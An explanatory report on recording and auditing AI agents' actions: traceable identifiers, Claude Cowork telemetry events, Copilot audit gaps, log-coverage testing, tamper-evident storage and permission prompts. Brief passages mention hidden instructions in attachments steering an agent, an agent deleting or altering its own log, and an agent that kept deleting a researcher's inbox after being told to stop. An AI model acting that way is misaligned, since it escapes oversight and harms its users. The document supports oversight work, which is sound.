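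- a task ID, which the assistant's program creates when the employee gives her instruction and which stays the same through every later step
- the employee's ID, to show on whose behalf the agents are acting
- the IDs of the assistant and the sub-agent, including which one started the other
- an ID for the request that started the sub-agent, and another for the tool call that sent the email
- the message ID, which travels with the email and appears in the supplier's copy

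If the supplier complains, the administrator can trace the message ID in the supplier's copy of the email to the tool call, then to the sub-agent, the request that started the sub-agent, the assistant, and finally the employee's instruction to pay three invoices. This works only if the sub-agent's program saves the message ID with the ID of the tool call. Otherwise she has to match the two records by time, which becomes unreliable when many agents send email at once.

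The programs around the language model should attach these identifiers, because the model might leave one out or copy it incorrectly, and a malicious attachment could tell it to use a false one. Agent 365 can show which other agents an agent called, but only on some connected platforms. If the sub-agent runs elsewhere, the operators of the two agents have to agree in advance to pass on the task ID and keep their records long enough for someone to compare them.

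The supplier doesn't need the whole chain, so the email can name the firm and carry a random reference number. The firm keeps the record that links the number to the employee and her agents. The supplier can then quote the number in a complaint without learning who gave the instruction or how the firm organises its agents.

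## Recording what the agent does and deciding who may read it

If the assistant used the employee's login, the mail log lists its email under her name. But the program that runs the model can keep a separate record of only the assistant's steps. If that record shows a call to the email tool at 09:16:22 and the mail log shows a message to the supplier at the same second, the administrator can be fairly sure that the assistant sent it.

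### Five kinds of event

A useful record covers the user's instruction, the model's responses, tool calls with their results, permission decisions, and errors. Reviewers need the instruction to judge whether sending the email went beyond what the user asked for. The responses include the assistant's final message to the employee, which may explain why she never checked her sent folder. Permission decisions need their own entries because a refused tool call never runs and has no result. Errors help explain odd behaviour. For example, if the bank's service timed out and the assistant tried again, that could be why the firm paid an invoice twice.

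The entries also need shared identifiers, like those that trace an action through several agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a fairly complete set. According to Anthropic, one identifier links every event to the prompt that triggered it, a second links a tool call to the model response that requested it, and a third links the permission decision for a call to its result. Recent versions also give each sub-agent an ID and record which agent started it.

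### OpenTelemetry and its unfinished vocabulary

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs describe and send telemetry. An agent's program sends its events to a collector, which passes them to the system the organisation uses to store and search logs. Because the format is open, the organisation can change that system without changing its agents.

The project also maintains "semantic conventions", which are agreed names for what events describe. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that the conventions for generative AI cover the model, the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) and, if someone opts in, the full content of prompts, responses, tool calls and results.

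These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* labels the part on agents "Development". Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August.

Greptime (2026), a database company, lists how the conventions changed between versions. One release renamed the field for the model's provider, another added conventions for MCP, and a third split the event for calling an agent into two kinds. The developers also stopped recording each message as a separate event, because long conversations produced too many to search easily. Existing software is supposed to keep sending the older names until someone opts in to the new ones, so two products that follow the conventions can use different names for the same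 thing.

A product can also send its events through OpenTelemetry without following the conventions, as Claude Code does with its token counts. Claude Code's field for input tokens leaves out text that the model's provider has cached from earlier requests, while the conventions count that text as input. If a request contains 2,000 new tokens and 30,000 cached ones, Claude Code's field contains 2,000 and the standard field would contain 32,000. A firm that compares two agents on one dashboard could wrongly conclude that one reads sixteen times as much as the other.

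A buyer who asks whether an agent "supports OpenTelemetry" therefore learns only that the events will arrive, not what they contain. Asking for a sample of the events from one real task is better.

### The event format of Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. It uses folders and services that the user connects to it. On the Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator can enter the address of a collector, and Cowork then sends it these events, which Anthropic documents publicly:

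| Event | When Cowork sends it | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | The user submits an instruction | Length of the text, and the text if the firm captures it |
| `assistant_response` | The model completes a response that includes text | The text, if the firm captures it |
| `tool_decision` | Someone or something allows or refuses a tool call | Tool, decision, source of the decision |
| `tool_result` | A tool finishes | Success or failure, duration, size of the result |
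| `api_request` | The program calls the model | Model, tokens, estimated cost |
| `api_error` | A call to the model fails | Error message, number of the attempt |

The last row covers only failed calls to the model. If the bank's service fails, the administrator has to look for a `tool_result` with `success` set to "false".

Every event that follows from one prompt has the same `prompt.id`. An administrator can filter the log by that value to see everything the assistant did in response to the instruction to pay the invoices, without any other work the employee gave it that morning. But a task can involve more than one prompt. If the assistant asks which account to use, the employee's typed answer is a new prompt with a new ID. To recover the whole task, the administrator has to search by `session.id` and decide where the task begins and ends.

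Events also have a number, `event.sequence`. According to the current version of Anthropic's *Monitoring* documentation, this counter starts again when a session resumes after stopping between prompts, for instance because the app restarted, although the `session.id` stays the same. An older version described it as a counter that increases throughout a session. Suppose the assistant produces events 1 to 40, the employee restarts the app over lunch, and the same session then produces events 1 to 22. Sorting by number would mix the morning's events with the afternoon's and could put the email to the supplier before the payments it mentions. Anthropic recommends sorting by time and using the number only for events with the same timestamp.

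### Who allowed the action

The `tool_decision` event has a `source` field, which is meant to show where a decision came from. Anthropic's help article, *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, says administrators can see whether the user approved an action, rejected it, or had already given a permission that let it run automatically. The technical documentation describes a less clear distinction. It explains each value by referring to the rules for one type of Claude Code session, in which a saved choice keeps the same label each time the agent reuses it.

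| `source` | What it can mean in Cowork | Did a person consider this call? |
|---|---|---|
| `user_temporary` | The user said yes to this call, or to an earlier one that covers it | Perhaps |
| `user_permanent` | The user chose "don't ask again", now or on an earlier occasion | Perhaps |
| `user_reject` | The user said no, or a saved rule refused the call | Perhaps |
| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the request or interrupted the assistant | The user gave no answer |
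| `hook` | A script that runs before tool calls decided | Not unless the script asked someone |
| `config` | A setting, a rule or a classifier decided, or the request for permission failed | No |

If the event for the supplier email contains `user_permanent`, the employee may have read the request and agreed to it, or she may have ticked "don't ask again" in September and not seen a request since. The value is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to prove that she approved this email.

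A classifier is a model that reviews tool calls in place of the user. When it decides, the source is `config` and a separate field, `classifier_verdict`, has one of four values. The classifier's decisions are `allow` and `block`. The value `no_verdict` means the check ran but produced no usable answer, and `unavailable` means it couldn't run or finish. Cowork refuses the call in both of these cases. Counting every refusal as a dangerous action would therefore overstate the danger, and even `block` sometimes results from a check that failed halfway.

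### Copilot's audit records

Cowork sends an event for each step, whereas one audit record for Copilot, Microsoft's family of AI assistants, typically covers a prompt and the responses to it. Microsoft creates these records automatically for organisations that have auditing switched on.

The most useful field is a list of the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed. Each entry can include the resource's identifier, name and confidentiality label, whether Copilot read, created or modified it, and whether the attempt succeeded. Another value shows whether Microsoft detected a hidden instruction in the resource. If it did, an administrator can search for other interactions that used the same resource.

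The field for messages contains identifiers and flags, and Microsoft lists no field for their text. To read a listed email, an investigator has to open it in the mailbox. Leaving the text out of the record protects privacy, but if the user has deleted the email, the reference leads to nothing, and if the user has edited a file, it leads to the changed version.

Microsoft's list of common fields also has no field for who approved an action. For the supplier email, Copilot's format would better show what the assistant had read, while Cowork's would better show how it got permission to send the email.

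### The invoice task as log entries

Five of the events from the invoice task might look like this in Cowork's format. The values are invented, and all five events would have the same `session.id` and `prompt.id`.

| Time | Event | Sent by default | Sent only if the firm captures content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | `user_prompt` | Length: 36 characters | "Pay the three invoices due this week" |
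| 09:14:11 | `tool_result` | `mcp_tool`, success, 412 ms, 6,480 bytes, decided by `config` | Mail service, read email, message 7731 |
| 09:15:33 | `tool_result` | `mcp_tool`, success, 1,870 ms, 310 bytes, decided by `user_temporary` | Bank service, make payment, payee, 640 euros |
| 09:16:20 | `tool_decision` | `mcp_tool`, accepted, decided by `user_permanent` | Mail service, send email |
| 09:16:22 | `tool_result` | `mcp_tool`, success, 655 ms, 94 bytes, decided by `user_permanent` | Recipient, subject, text of the email |

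Without content, the log lists all three actions by the employee's assistant (reading something, paying someone and writing to someone) as `mcp_tool`. Claude Code uses this placeholder for any tool from an MCP server that the user or firm has added, but keeps the names of services built into Anthropic's desktop app. According to Anthropic's help article, Cowork also exports the names of added servers and their tools only when the firm captures tool details.

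The default export therefore answers fewer questions than the word "metadata" suggests:

| Question | From metadata alone | What else the administrator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whose assistant was working, and when? | Yes | |
| How many tool calls did it make, and did any fail? | Yes | |
| Did anyone approve the calls? | In part | The user's saved permissions |
| Did it make payments or send email? | No, if those tools come from an added service | Tool details |
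| Who received the money and the message? | No | Tool details |
| What had the employee asked for? | No | The prompt |
| Why did it write to the supplier? | No | The emails it had read |

The last question is difficult to answer even for a firm that captures content. The setting for tool details covers a tool's input, which includes the text of an outgoing email, but a different setting covers the tool's output, which includes the text of an incoming one. Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress* lists the output setting for "third-party deployments", in which an organisation runs the model through Google, Amazon or Microsoft. In Claude Code, tool output goes into traces, a separate type of telemetry that follows a request from step to step, and Cowork offers traces only on third-party deployments. A firm on an ordinary Anthropic plan should run a test task before assuming it can see what the assistant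 read.

The log also cuts off long text. Cowork's older documentation and Claude Code's current documentation both give limits of 512 characters for any single value in a tool input and about 4,000 for the whole input. If the assistant promised the supplier something in the third paragraph of a message, the log might not include that promise.

A refused payment may leave even less of a record. In Claude Code, the amount and payee are in the `tool_result`, which exists only if the tool ran. If a call to an MCP tool is refused, the fields Anthropic lists would identify the bank service and the payment tool, but not the amount the assistant tried to send.

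### What Cowork sends by default, and what it always sends

Current versions of Cowork send only metadata unless the organisation changes a setting called `otlpContentCapture` on its employees' devices. Anthropic says that some older versions also send prompts, responses and tool inputs if nobody has configured the setting, and Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, describes Cowork as exporting full details automatically. To ensure that a device sends no such content, an administrator has to set the value to an empty list (`[]`) rather than leave it blank, because Cowork treats a blank value as not set.

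Some personal information goes to the collector whatever she chooses:

- The paths of the folders that the user connects. A path such as "Documents/Complaint about my manager" reveals a good deal without a word of the file.
- The user's email address, on first-party deployments, where people sign in with an Anthropic account. Third-party deployments identify the user through a different field.
- The login name on the computer.
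- Error messages from calls to the model, which can repeat part of the request that failed.

Third-party deployments have one more exception. If an organisation has Cowork scan "skills" (packaged instructions for the agent), the log can include a summary that quotes the skill even when content capture is off.

An administrator can remove these fields at the collector before anyone stores or reads them, but she has to do so deliberately, and she loses useful information each time. Without the folder paths, for example, she can't find out which employees had connected a folder that later turned out to contain a malicious file.

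The setting doesn't cover every session either. Tasks that someone starts on the web or a phone and scheduled tasks in the cloud send only metadata. If the employee gives the same instruction from her phone, the firm gets the metadata but not the payees, even though it has turned on tool details.

### The cost of keeping more

Tool details let the firm establish whom the assistant paid and what it wrote. They also contain search terms, file paths, web addresses and commands, and a command can include a password. Capturing prompts lets the firm compare the assistant's actions with the employee's instruction, but she may type things into an assistant that she would never put in an email to her boss. In recent versions, capturing prompts also captures the model's replies, which might summarise a letter from her doctor that the assistant came across while looking for invoices.

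Tool output and complete requests to the model are the most useful records for explaining why the agent did something. They are also the most intrusive, because they can include the text of emails from people who have never heard of Cowork or agreed to have their messages recorded.

Metadata takes up little storage. If the model requests one tool call at a time, the invoice task produces about 62 events: 1 prompt, 21 calls to the model, 20 decisions and 20 results. At an assumed 1 kilobyte per event, that is 62 kilobytes. A firm with 100 employees who each gave their assistants ten such tasks a day, 250 days a year, would collect about 15 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

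Complete requests take up much more space because each one contains the whole conversation so far. Suppose the first is 20 kilobytes and every tool call adds 10. The 21 requests then total 21 × 20 + 10 × (0 + 1 + … + 20) = 2,520 kilobytes, about 40 times as much as the metadata, and the same firm would collect about 630 gigabytes a year. Doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the part that comes from the growing conversation. Claude Code limits this by cutting each request at 60 kilobytes by default, but that leaves incomplete records of the longest tasks, which are often the ones someone needs to investigate.

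The small firm would do better to keep the details of actions that have an effect outside the assistant, such as payments, messages and deletions, and only a reference for what the assistant reads. Metadata alone would show 20 anonymous tool calls, while full capture would copy 12 emails to a second place to explain one. Cowork has no setting for treating actions and reads differently, but the firm can turn on tool details and have the collector delete the inputs of tools that only read. The collector should keep each email's identifier so that an investigator with the right to open the mailbox can find the original.

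### Transcripts as a second record

Telemetry may not be the only record. Anthropic also offers a Compliance API, which lets an organisation's own software retrieve conversations, files and activity records. On the Enterprise plan, this includes transcripts of Cowork sessions. In a course for administrators, Anthropic describes telemetry as optional and the Compliance API as the record to rely on for content. However, its Claude Code documentation calls telemetry events "the audit data source" for that product.

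The two descriptions are compatible if the firm uses telemetry to notice that something happened and transcripts to find out exactly what. But a firm that has set `otlpContentCapture` to an empty list and switched on the Compliance API can still access what its employees type, so anyone assessing the arrangement's privacy has to look at both the telemetry setting and the API.

Some transcripts, including those of sessions on employees' own computers, exist only from the day the firm turns on the Compliance API. The firm therefore has to decide whether to turn it on before giving people the assistant, rather than after the first complaint.

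### Who should read which records

Anthropic's course warns that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control" and advises sending the records to a review process that already has a named owner. It has less to say about who should be kept out. The principle that Chan and colleagues set out, that each party should get only the detail its purpose requires, leads to something like this for an ordinary firm:

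| Reader | What they can read | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | Everything about her own tasks, including content | At any time |
| IT support | Errors, durations and costs, without names where possible | Routinely |
| Security administrator | Metadata with names, for all agents | Routinely |
| Investigator | Content of the tasks connected with an incident | After a second person approves a written request |
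| Finance and auditors | Payments, payees and approvals | When they check the accounts |
| Line manager | Totals for the team | On request |

The employee comes first among the people who should be able to read the record, because only she knows what she meant to ask for. But Cowork sends its telemetry to the organisation's collector, where she can't read it unless the firm gives her access. With access, she could notice the supplier email weeks before an administrator would.

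The second person's approval matters because the administrator who manages the collector can usually read everything in it. Storing content separately, with its own access list, lets the firm enforce the rule. The firm should also log each time someone opens the content and why, and have somebody outside the IT department check those entries now and then.

### How long to keep them

Metadata needs a longer retention period than content. People tend to discover a wrong payment or a strange email within weeks, when they reconcile the accounts or a supplier calls. Keeping content for ninety days would cover most of these cases, and the firm can keep the records of an open case longer. Slower problems, such as an assistant contacting more and more outsiders, are visible in a year of metadata without the text. These periods are starting points, and a firm with a high-risk system or duties under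 accounting law will have to keep certain records longer.

Suppliers keep records for very different periods. Microsoft keeps audit records of other companies' AI applications for 180 days and charges by the number of records. Anthropic keeps the Compliance API's activity records for six years. It also keeps transcripts of Cowork sessions on employees' computers for six years, unless the organisation sets a shorter period. If the organisation has enabled its settings for US health data, Anthropic deletes the transcripts after 30 days. It keeps chats indefinitely by default. Six years is a long time to hold everything an employee typed to an assistant, so a firm that turns on the Compliance API should choose a period on the same day.

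Anthropic applies one retention period to the whole organisation, and the minimum is 30 days. In the course's fictional company, the payments team needs a shorter period than the other departments want, so everyone gets the shorter one. The reviewer copies whatever the company must keep into a separate archive before Anthropic deletes it. The archive and the collector also need deletion dates, because deleting a transcript at Anthropic doesn't delete copies the company has already exported.

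### What to tell the people who use the agent

Employees need to know what the firm records before they decide what to type and which folders to connect. A sentence about "monitoring for security purposes" doesn't help with either decision. A firm that had adopted the arrangement above could write:

> When you use the assistant, we record the time, the tools it uses, how it got permission, your email address and the names of the folders you connect. For payments, outgoing messages and deletions, we also record the details. We keep the details for 90 days and the rest for a year. Your manager can't read records about you. The security team can open the details only to investigate a specific incident, and two people have to agree. You can see the records of your own tasks at any time.

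The notice should also appear when it applies, such as in a line next to the button for connecting a folder. Someone connecting a folder is thinking about the files in it, and is unlikely to remember from her first week at the firm that the folder's name goes into a log.

Each sentence in the notice has to match the settings. If the Compliance API is on, the notice has to mention the transcripts. If a laptop still has an old version of Cowork and nobody has configured content capture, the firm is collecting prompts that it has told the employee it doesn't collect. The administrator can check for this by giving the assistant a task that contains a made-up word and searching the collector for that word.

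## Finding gaps in the record

Searching the collector for a made-up word can show that a firm records more than it promised. Recording too little is harder to detect, because an unrecorded event leaves nothing to search for. If the log of the invoice task listed only 19 of the 20 tool calls and omitted the email to the supplier, it would still look complete.

### How actions go missing

An administrator may know that "auditing is on" without knowing which products and events that includes. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) describes five places where an organisation has to configure its Microsoft 365 logs, each of which can fail in its own way. If nobody subscribes to one of the feeds, Copilot's audit activity disappears without warning. By default, one table of events covers only about 40% of the activity in Microsoft's main audit log, and nothing in the data shows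 that the rest is missing. Unregistered agents can be absent for the same reason.

The log can also miss work done on the user's own device. Anthropic builds its transcripts of these sessions from the requests that reach its servers, and it installs nothing on the computer. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, they show what the user asked Claude to do and what Claude returned, but not what happened on the device. If the assistant wrote and ran a short script to tidy the invoice folder, the transcript would contain the script and whatever it printed. If the script deleted a file without printing anything, the transcript wouldn't show which file. For Cowork, an administrator can see more of this activity by running her organisation's endpoint detection software, which watches a computer for signs of attack, inside the virtual machine where Cowork runs code. Anthropic's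 *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* lists this as a beta for macOS and Windows that doesn't cover cloud sessions.

Sometimes recording starts too late. Anthropic's activity feed has no entries from before an organisation first enabled the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Visibility* warns that switching the API off for a while also leaves a gap. If the first entry in a log is from 1 October, the administrator can't tell from the log whether the work began that day or earlier.

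An entry can also exist but lack the information an investigator needs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the activity feed stopped including file names and document titles on 24 September 2026, even for activities it had already recorded. An administrator can still look up a name by its ID, but only with an access key that has permission to read user data. A saved search for file names containing "invoice" would have stopped finding anything. Transcripts also replace each image and PDF with a placeholder. If the assistant passed the four attachments to the model as PDFs, an investigator could see that it had read four documents but not the amounts in them.

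Administrators can create gaps themselves when they copy records. New messages usually take a few minutes to appear in Anthropic's transcripts, so a program that runs every hour and fetches only the sessions active since its previous run can miss messages. If a session's last message hasn't appeared when the program runs, it will never reach the firm's archive, because every later request covers only later activity. Anthropic recommends overlapping the periods that successive requests cover and removing duplicates. Filtering cloud sessions by user also leaves out runs of scheduled tasks, because each run belongs to an agent rather than a person.

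An agent with write access to its own log may change it, even without bad intentions. An assistant told to free up disk space could delete its log folder as clutter, and one that followed a hidden instruction could remove a single entry. The program around the model should therefore send each event straight to a system that the agent has no permission to change.

Anthropic keeps its transcripts on its own servers, but they depend partly on a program on the user's computer. That program sends earlier replies back to the model as conversation history, and Anthropic can't always match them to replies it captured. It marks the unmatched ones `client_asserted`, meaning nobody has verified that the model wrote them.

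### Copilot's missing file names

In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot could use a file without the file appearing in the audit entry. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed this on 4 July while testing software his company was developing, and reported it to Microsoft immediately. His account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, is the main source for what followed. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft still listed the problem as one it was trying to reproduce. On 2 August Microsoft told him that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish his findings on 18 August.

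On 14 August Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the problem. It had also declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to look up known flaws. Its first reason was that customers didn't need to do anything, because Microsoft would install the fix itself. When Korman objected that this contradicted Microsoft's policy, the company replied that it had classified the flaw as "important" rather than "critical", which put it below the threshold for a CVE. Korman reports no separate reason for not notifying customers.

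Microsoft's first reason makes sense for flaws that stop mattering once repaired, but a gap in an audit log still matters after the repair because people go back to old entries. Someone investigating a leak from July 2025 needs to know that a file may have been in use even though no Copilot entry names it. An administrator trying to find every assistant that opened a malicious attachment also needs to know about the gap, because a search for the attachment's name will miss the entries that lack it.

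The gap was probably open for at least a year. heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had pointed out the logging errors at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. How many entries they affected is less clear. Korman came across the problem by chance, so he thinks any organisation with Copilot licences probably has an incorrect log, but he gives no figure. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* presents the claims as allegations and lists his post as its only report.

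Some independent evidence suggests that the repair worked. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, describes a single test in which Copilot summarised a known file and the file's details then appeared in the audit record. The article also reports a second list of the files Copilot had consulted, in a compliance record stored in the tester's mailbox. An administrator could compare the two lists, but Microsoft produces both, so one fault might affect them together.

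### Cowork before and after August 2026

Anthropic, by contrast, disclosed that audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports did not capture Cowork activity (*Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, copy archived on 27 March 2026). It told organisations that needed audit trails for compliance "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads". But Cowork was on by default, so it might have been running outside the audit log without the knowledge of an administrator who hadn't read the page. Conversation histories were on users' computers, and administrators couldn't export them centrally. Telemetry was available, but Anthropic warned that it did not replace audit logging for compliance, and the warning was still there in November.

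On 11 August 2026 Anthropic announced that the Compliance API now covered Cowork on desktop, web and mobile, as well as Claude Code in the terminal and the desktop app. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* described this as a beta for Enterprise customers that did not include:

- Claude Code on the web
- Claude Code accessed through the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers
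- sessions run on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry

An August copy of Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* still called the coverage a beta. By November Anthropic had dropped that label for Cowork and Claude Code, but the exclusions had hardly changed. The Compliance API still left out Claude Code's cloud sessions, any Claude Code session that used a developer's API key or another company's cloud, and sessions on users' computers if a zero data retention arrangement covered those sessions. The API isn't available on the Team plan, so if the small firm in the invoice example uses that plan, it has telemetry but no central transcripts.

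The extension did not add records for the earlier months either. If a supplier now asks about an email that Cowork sent in March, the firm will probably have to look for the conversation on the employee's computer.

### Testing the record with known actions

Korman found the Copilot gap because he knew what Copilot had just done and could check whether the log agreed. An administrator can do the same on purpose, using test accounts and harmless files:

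1. Write a list of actions, with the employee, the agent and the log entry that each should produce. Cover every way that staff use the agent, such as from a laptop, from a phone and on a schedule. Include an action that fails and one that someone refuses.
2. Give each action its own marker, such as a made-up file name or email subject. If the firm collects only metadata, leave several minutes between actions and match them by time.
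3. Run the actions and confirm each one from the other end, for example in the inbox of a test supplier. The agent may skip a step, and an action that never happened isn't missing from the log.
4. Wait a day, so that slow processing doesn't look like a gap.
5. Compare the list with the log in both directions. Count actions with no entry, entries with the wrong person or agent, entries with blank fields, and entries that match no action on the list.

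If the firm has both telemetry and transcripts, it should check each separately. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* mentions a shared account identifier for matching the two.

A test with 20 actions might produce these invented results:

| How the agent acted | Actions done | In the log | In the log under the right names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls from a laptop | 8 | 8 | 8 |
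| Tool calls from a phone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Scheduled task | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Script the agent wrote and ran | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 15 |

Coverage is the number of actions in the log divided by the number done, here 18 / 20 = 90%. Only 15 of the 20, or 75%, are in the log under the right names. The total also doesn't show where the gaps are. Half of the script's actions are missing from the log, which is the most useful result because the administrator can act on it by restricting scripts or monitoring the device.

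Twenty actions are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of everything the agent does, true coverage could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%.

A test that finds no missing actions doesn't prove that the log is complete. Suppose the log misses each action with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it records all n actions in a test is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5% and 60 actions, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. An administrator who finds no misses in 60 actions can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, a miss rate above about 5%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of actions. With 20 actions, a test with no misses rules out only a rate above about 14%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 actions.

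These figures hold only if the actions are independent. She learns little more from 60 emails sent in one session than from one, because if the log doesn't cover that session, all 60 will be missing. She should spread the actions over different days, devices and users. The 5% limit also applies only to the mix she tested. If she divides 60 actions equally among six ways of using the agent, and the log contains all ten actions for one of them, she can rule out only a miss rate above about 26% for that use.

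If a product is outside the log's coverage, none of its actions are recorded, so a single test action is enough to reveal the gap. An intermittent fault, like Copilot's, takes far more test actions to find.

The administrator should repeat the test whenever the agent or the logging system changes. She may not hear about every change, so she should also schedule one harmless action a day and set an alert to go off if its log entry doesn't arrive. She would then learn within about a day if someone had switched the recording off.

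### What append-only storage and signatures prove

The test checks only whether events reach the log. Append-only storage and signed records are meant to protect them from later changes.

Append-only storage allows new entries but prevents old ones from being changed or deleted, usually until a set date. If the invoice assistant's events are stored this way, neither the assistant nor the employee can later remove the entry for the supplier email. An administrator who can delete the whole store or move the date earlier can still get around this protection.

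Signed records make changes detectable even if the storage allows them. The logging program calculates a hash of each entry, a short string that changes if even one character of the entry does, and includes it in the next entry. If someone edits entry 17, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 18. A forger could recalculate every later hash, so the program also signs each entry with a secret key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

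Valid signatures prove that the holder of the key signed exactly this text. An unbroken chain of hashes proves that nobody has since removed, inserted or reordered entries in the middle. The chain doesn't reveal whether someone has cut off the end, because the first 30 entries of a 40-entry log also form a valid chain. To make such a cut detectable, the firm can regularly send the latest hash and the number of entries to an outsider such as its auditor. The agent also must not have access to the key, or it could sign entries of its own.

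Hashes and signatures cannot show that the program recorded every event. If the assistant writes to the supplier and the program fails to create an entry, the log goes straight from the third payment to the assistant's final message. Every hash still matches and every signature is valid, because no entry was removed. Signing Copilot's audit records in 2025 would have protected the incomplete entries from tampering but would not have supplied the missing file names.

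Evidence that the agent's log missed an event has to come from another source. If the bank statement lists three payments and the agent's log contains two, the log has missed one. The mail service's log can likewise show whether the email to the supplier is missing from the agent's log. If the agent only read a file on the employee's laptop, there may be no second record unless the firm also monitors the device.

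## Writing permission requests that people can judge

By the time the mail log lists the assistant's message to the supplier, the message is in the supplier's inbox. A permission request, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before it happens, could have stopped it. Suppose the assistant had paused before sending and shown the employee this:

> `mail-connector` wants to run `messages_dispatch`
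>
> `{"thread": 7731, "rcpt": ["billing@northgate.example"], "body_ref": "draft_02"}`
>
> Allow / Always allow / Deny

The request is accurate, and she could guess from the address that it involves a supplier. But she can't read the message, because the request contains only a reference to a draft. She also can't tell whether "Always allow" covers this supplier, this task or every email the assistant writes.

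### What a request has to tell her

To decide, the employee needs five pieces of information, and the program around the model has to get each of them from somewhere it can trust:

| What she needs to know | For the supplier email | Where the program can get it |
|---|---|---|
| The consequence | An email goes to someone outside the firm | A description of the tool that a person has checked |
| The data, recipient or amount | The address and the full text | The tool call itself |
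| Why the task needs it | The supplier asked for confirmation | The model's stated reason, next to her own instruction |
| Whether she can undo it | No | The same checked description |
| How long the permission lasts | This email only | The program's own settings |

As with the identifiers in the log, the program should copy the recipient and the amount from the tool call it is about to carry out, instead of relying on the model to supply them. If the call changes after she has agreed, the program should ask her again.

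Only the model can supply its reason for the action, and that reason may be wrong. Placing it beside the employee's own words lets her compare the two:

> **Send an email to Northgate Supplies?**
>
> To: billing@northgate.example (outside your company)
>
> Message: "Hello, we paid invoice 2088 this morning. Kind regards"
>
> You asked: "Pay the three invoices due this week"
>
> The assistant's reason: The supplier wants to know when you have paid.
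>
> You can't take this email back. Your answer applies to this email only.
>
> Send email / Don't send

The buttons name the action, so she can see what will happen even if she skips the text. The program doesn't have to determine whether the email is overreach, because she can see that she asked for payments and is getting an email.

The three payments could share one request that lists each payee and amount, the total of 1,840 euros and the account the money comes from. "The bank can stop these payments until 5 p.m. today" would be a better description than "reversible", if the firm knows that to be true. For the 12 emails, she could give one permission before the task starts that lets the assistant read her invoice folder until the payments are done.

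*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used similar requests in an experiment. Each request described the action in plain language, included the data, recipient or amount involved, and did not recommend approval. The tool's technical name appeared only if people opened a "more info" box. Participants still approved many actions that nobody had asked for, so clear wording isn't enough. Yan did not compare wordings and leaves that to future work. The case for stating the purpose, the duration and whether the action is reversible therefore rests on what people need to know to decide, not yet on a test with agents.

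The surrounding program also has to enforce the request. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent had only a text instruction to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

### Why phone permissions fit agents badly

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions when someone installed it. Since 2015, Android has asked for the more sensitive ones while the app is running. Yan takes two lessons from research on these systems. The first is that people may overlook or misunderstand permissions, and the evidence includes a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues. The second is that an action can be acceptable in one situation and unacceptable in another, which a 2015 field study by Wijesekera and colleagues supports. For example, a map app can reasonably use someone's location while she is looking for a street, but she may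 object if it does the same overnight.

Phone permissions work fairly well when the developer has decided in advance what the app does. Someone who gives a voice recorder access to the microphone can predict most of what will follow. But an agent chooses its actions as it works. When the employee connected her mailbox, neither she nor the assistant's maker could have listed the messages the assistant would send. Agents that use MCP also look up tools while they work, so new ones can become available partway through a task.

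Like the new Windows switches, phone permissions control only what a program can access. A single switch for "mail" can't let an agent find an invoice while stopping it from forwarding a contract to a competitor.

Asking about each tool by name is not much better. A tool called `update_record` might correct a phone number or cancel an order. One called `create_event` might only add a lunch to the employee's calendar, or it might also email an invitation to forty people. Yan points out that nobody centrally checks whether the names and descriptions of MCP tools fully cover their effects.

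An agent can also produce the same effect with different tools. Claude Cowork, for example, asks for explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file. But Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that this protection does not apply to "computer use", in which Claude clicks and types on the screen. Claude asks before it uses each application, so someone who lets it use a file manager has also allowed it to delete files there without another request.

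### Sorting tools by consequence

The alternative is to organise requests around consequences that people recognise. For an experiment, Yan chose four: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five of the 18 actions in Yan's scripted day fell outside all four, but these consequences are easier to judge than a list of tool names.

Someone has to decide which tools belong in which category. An organisation may connect hundreds, so Yan tested whether a language model could do the sorting. The system was a proxy between the agent and an MCP server. When the agent looked up the available tools, the proxy passed each tool's name, description and list of inputs to a model, claude-sonnet-5. The model labelled the tool in three ways:

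- the type of action, such as reading, modifying, deleting, sending or spending, with more than one label where necessary
- whether it handled sensitive data, such as health, financial or location data
- whether it affected only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world

The proxy saved the labels. When the agent later called the tool, the proxy looked up the user's rules for those labels and allowed the call, asked the user or refused. If two rules applied, the proxy followed the stricter one. If the model failed to produce a valid label or had low confidence in its label, the proxy asked the user.

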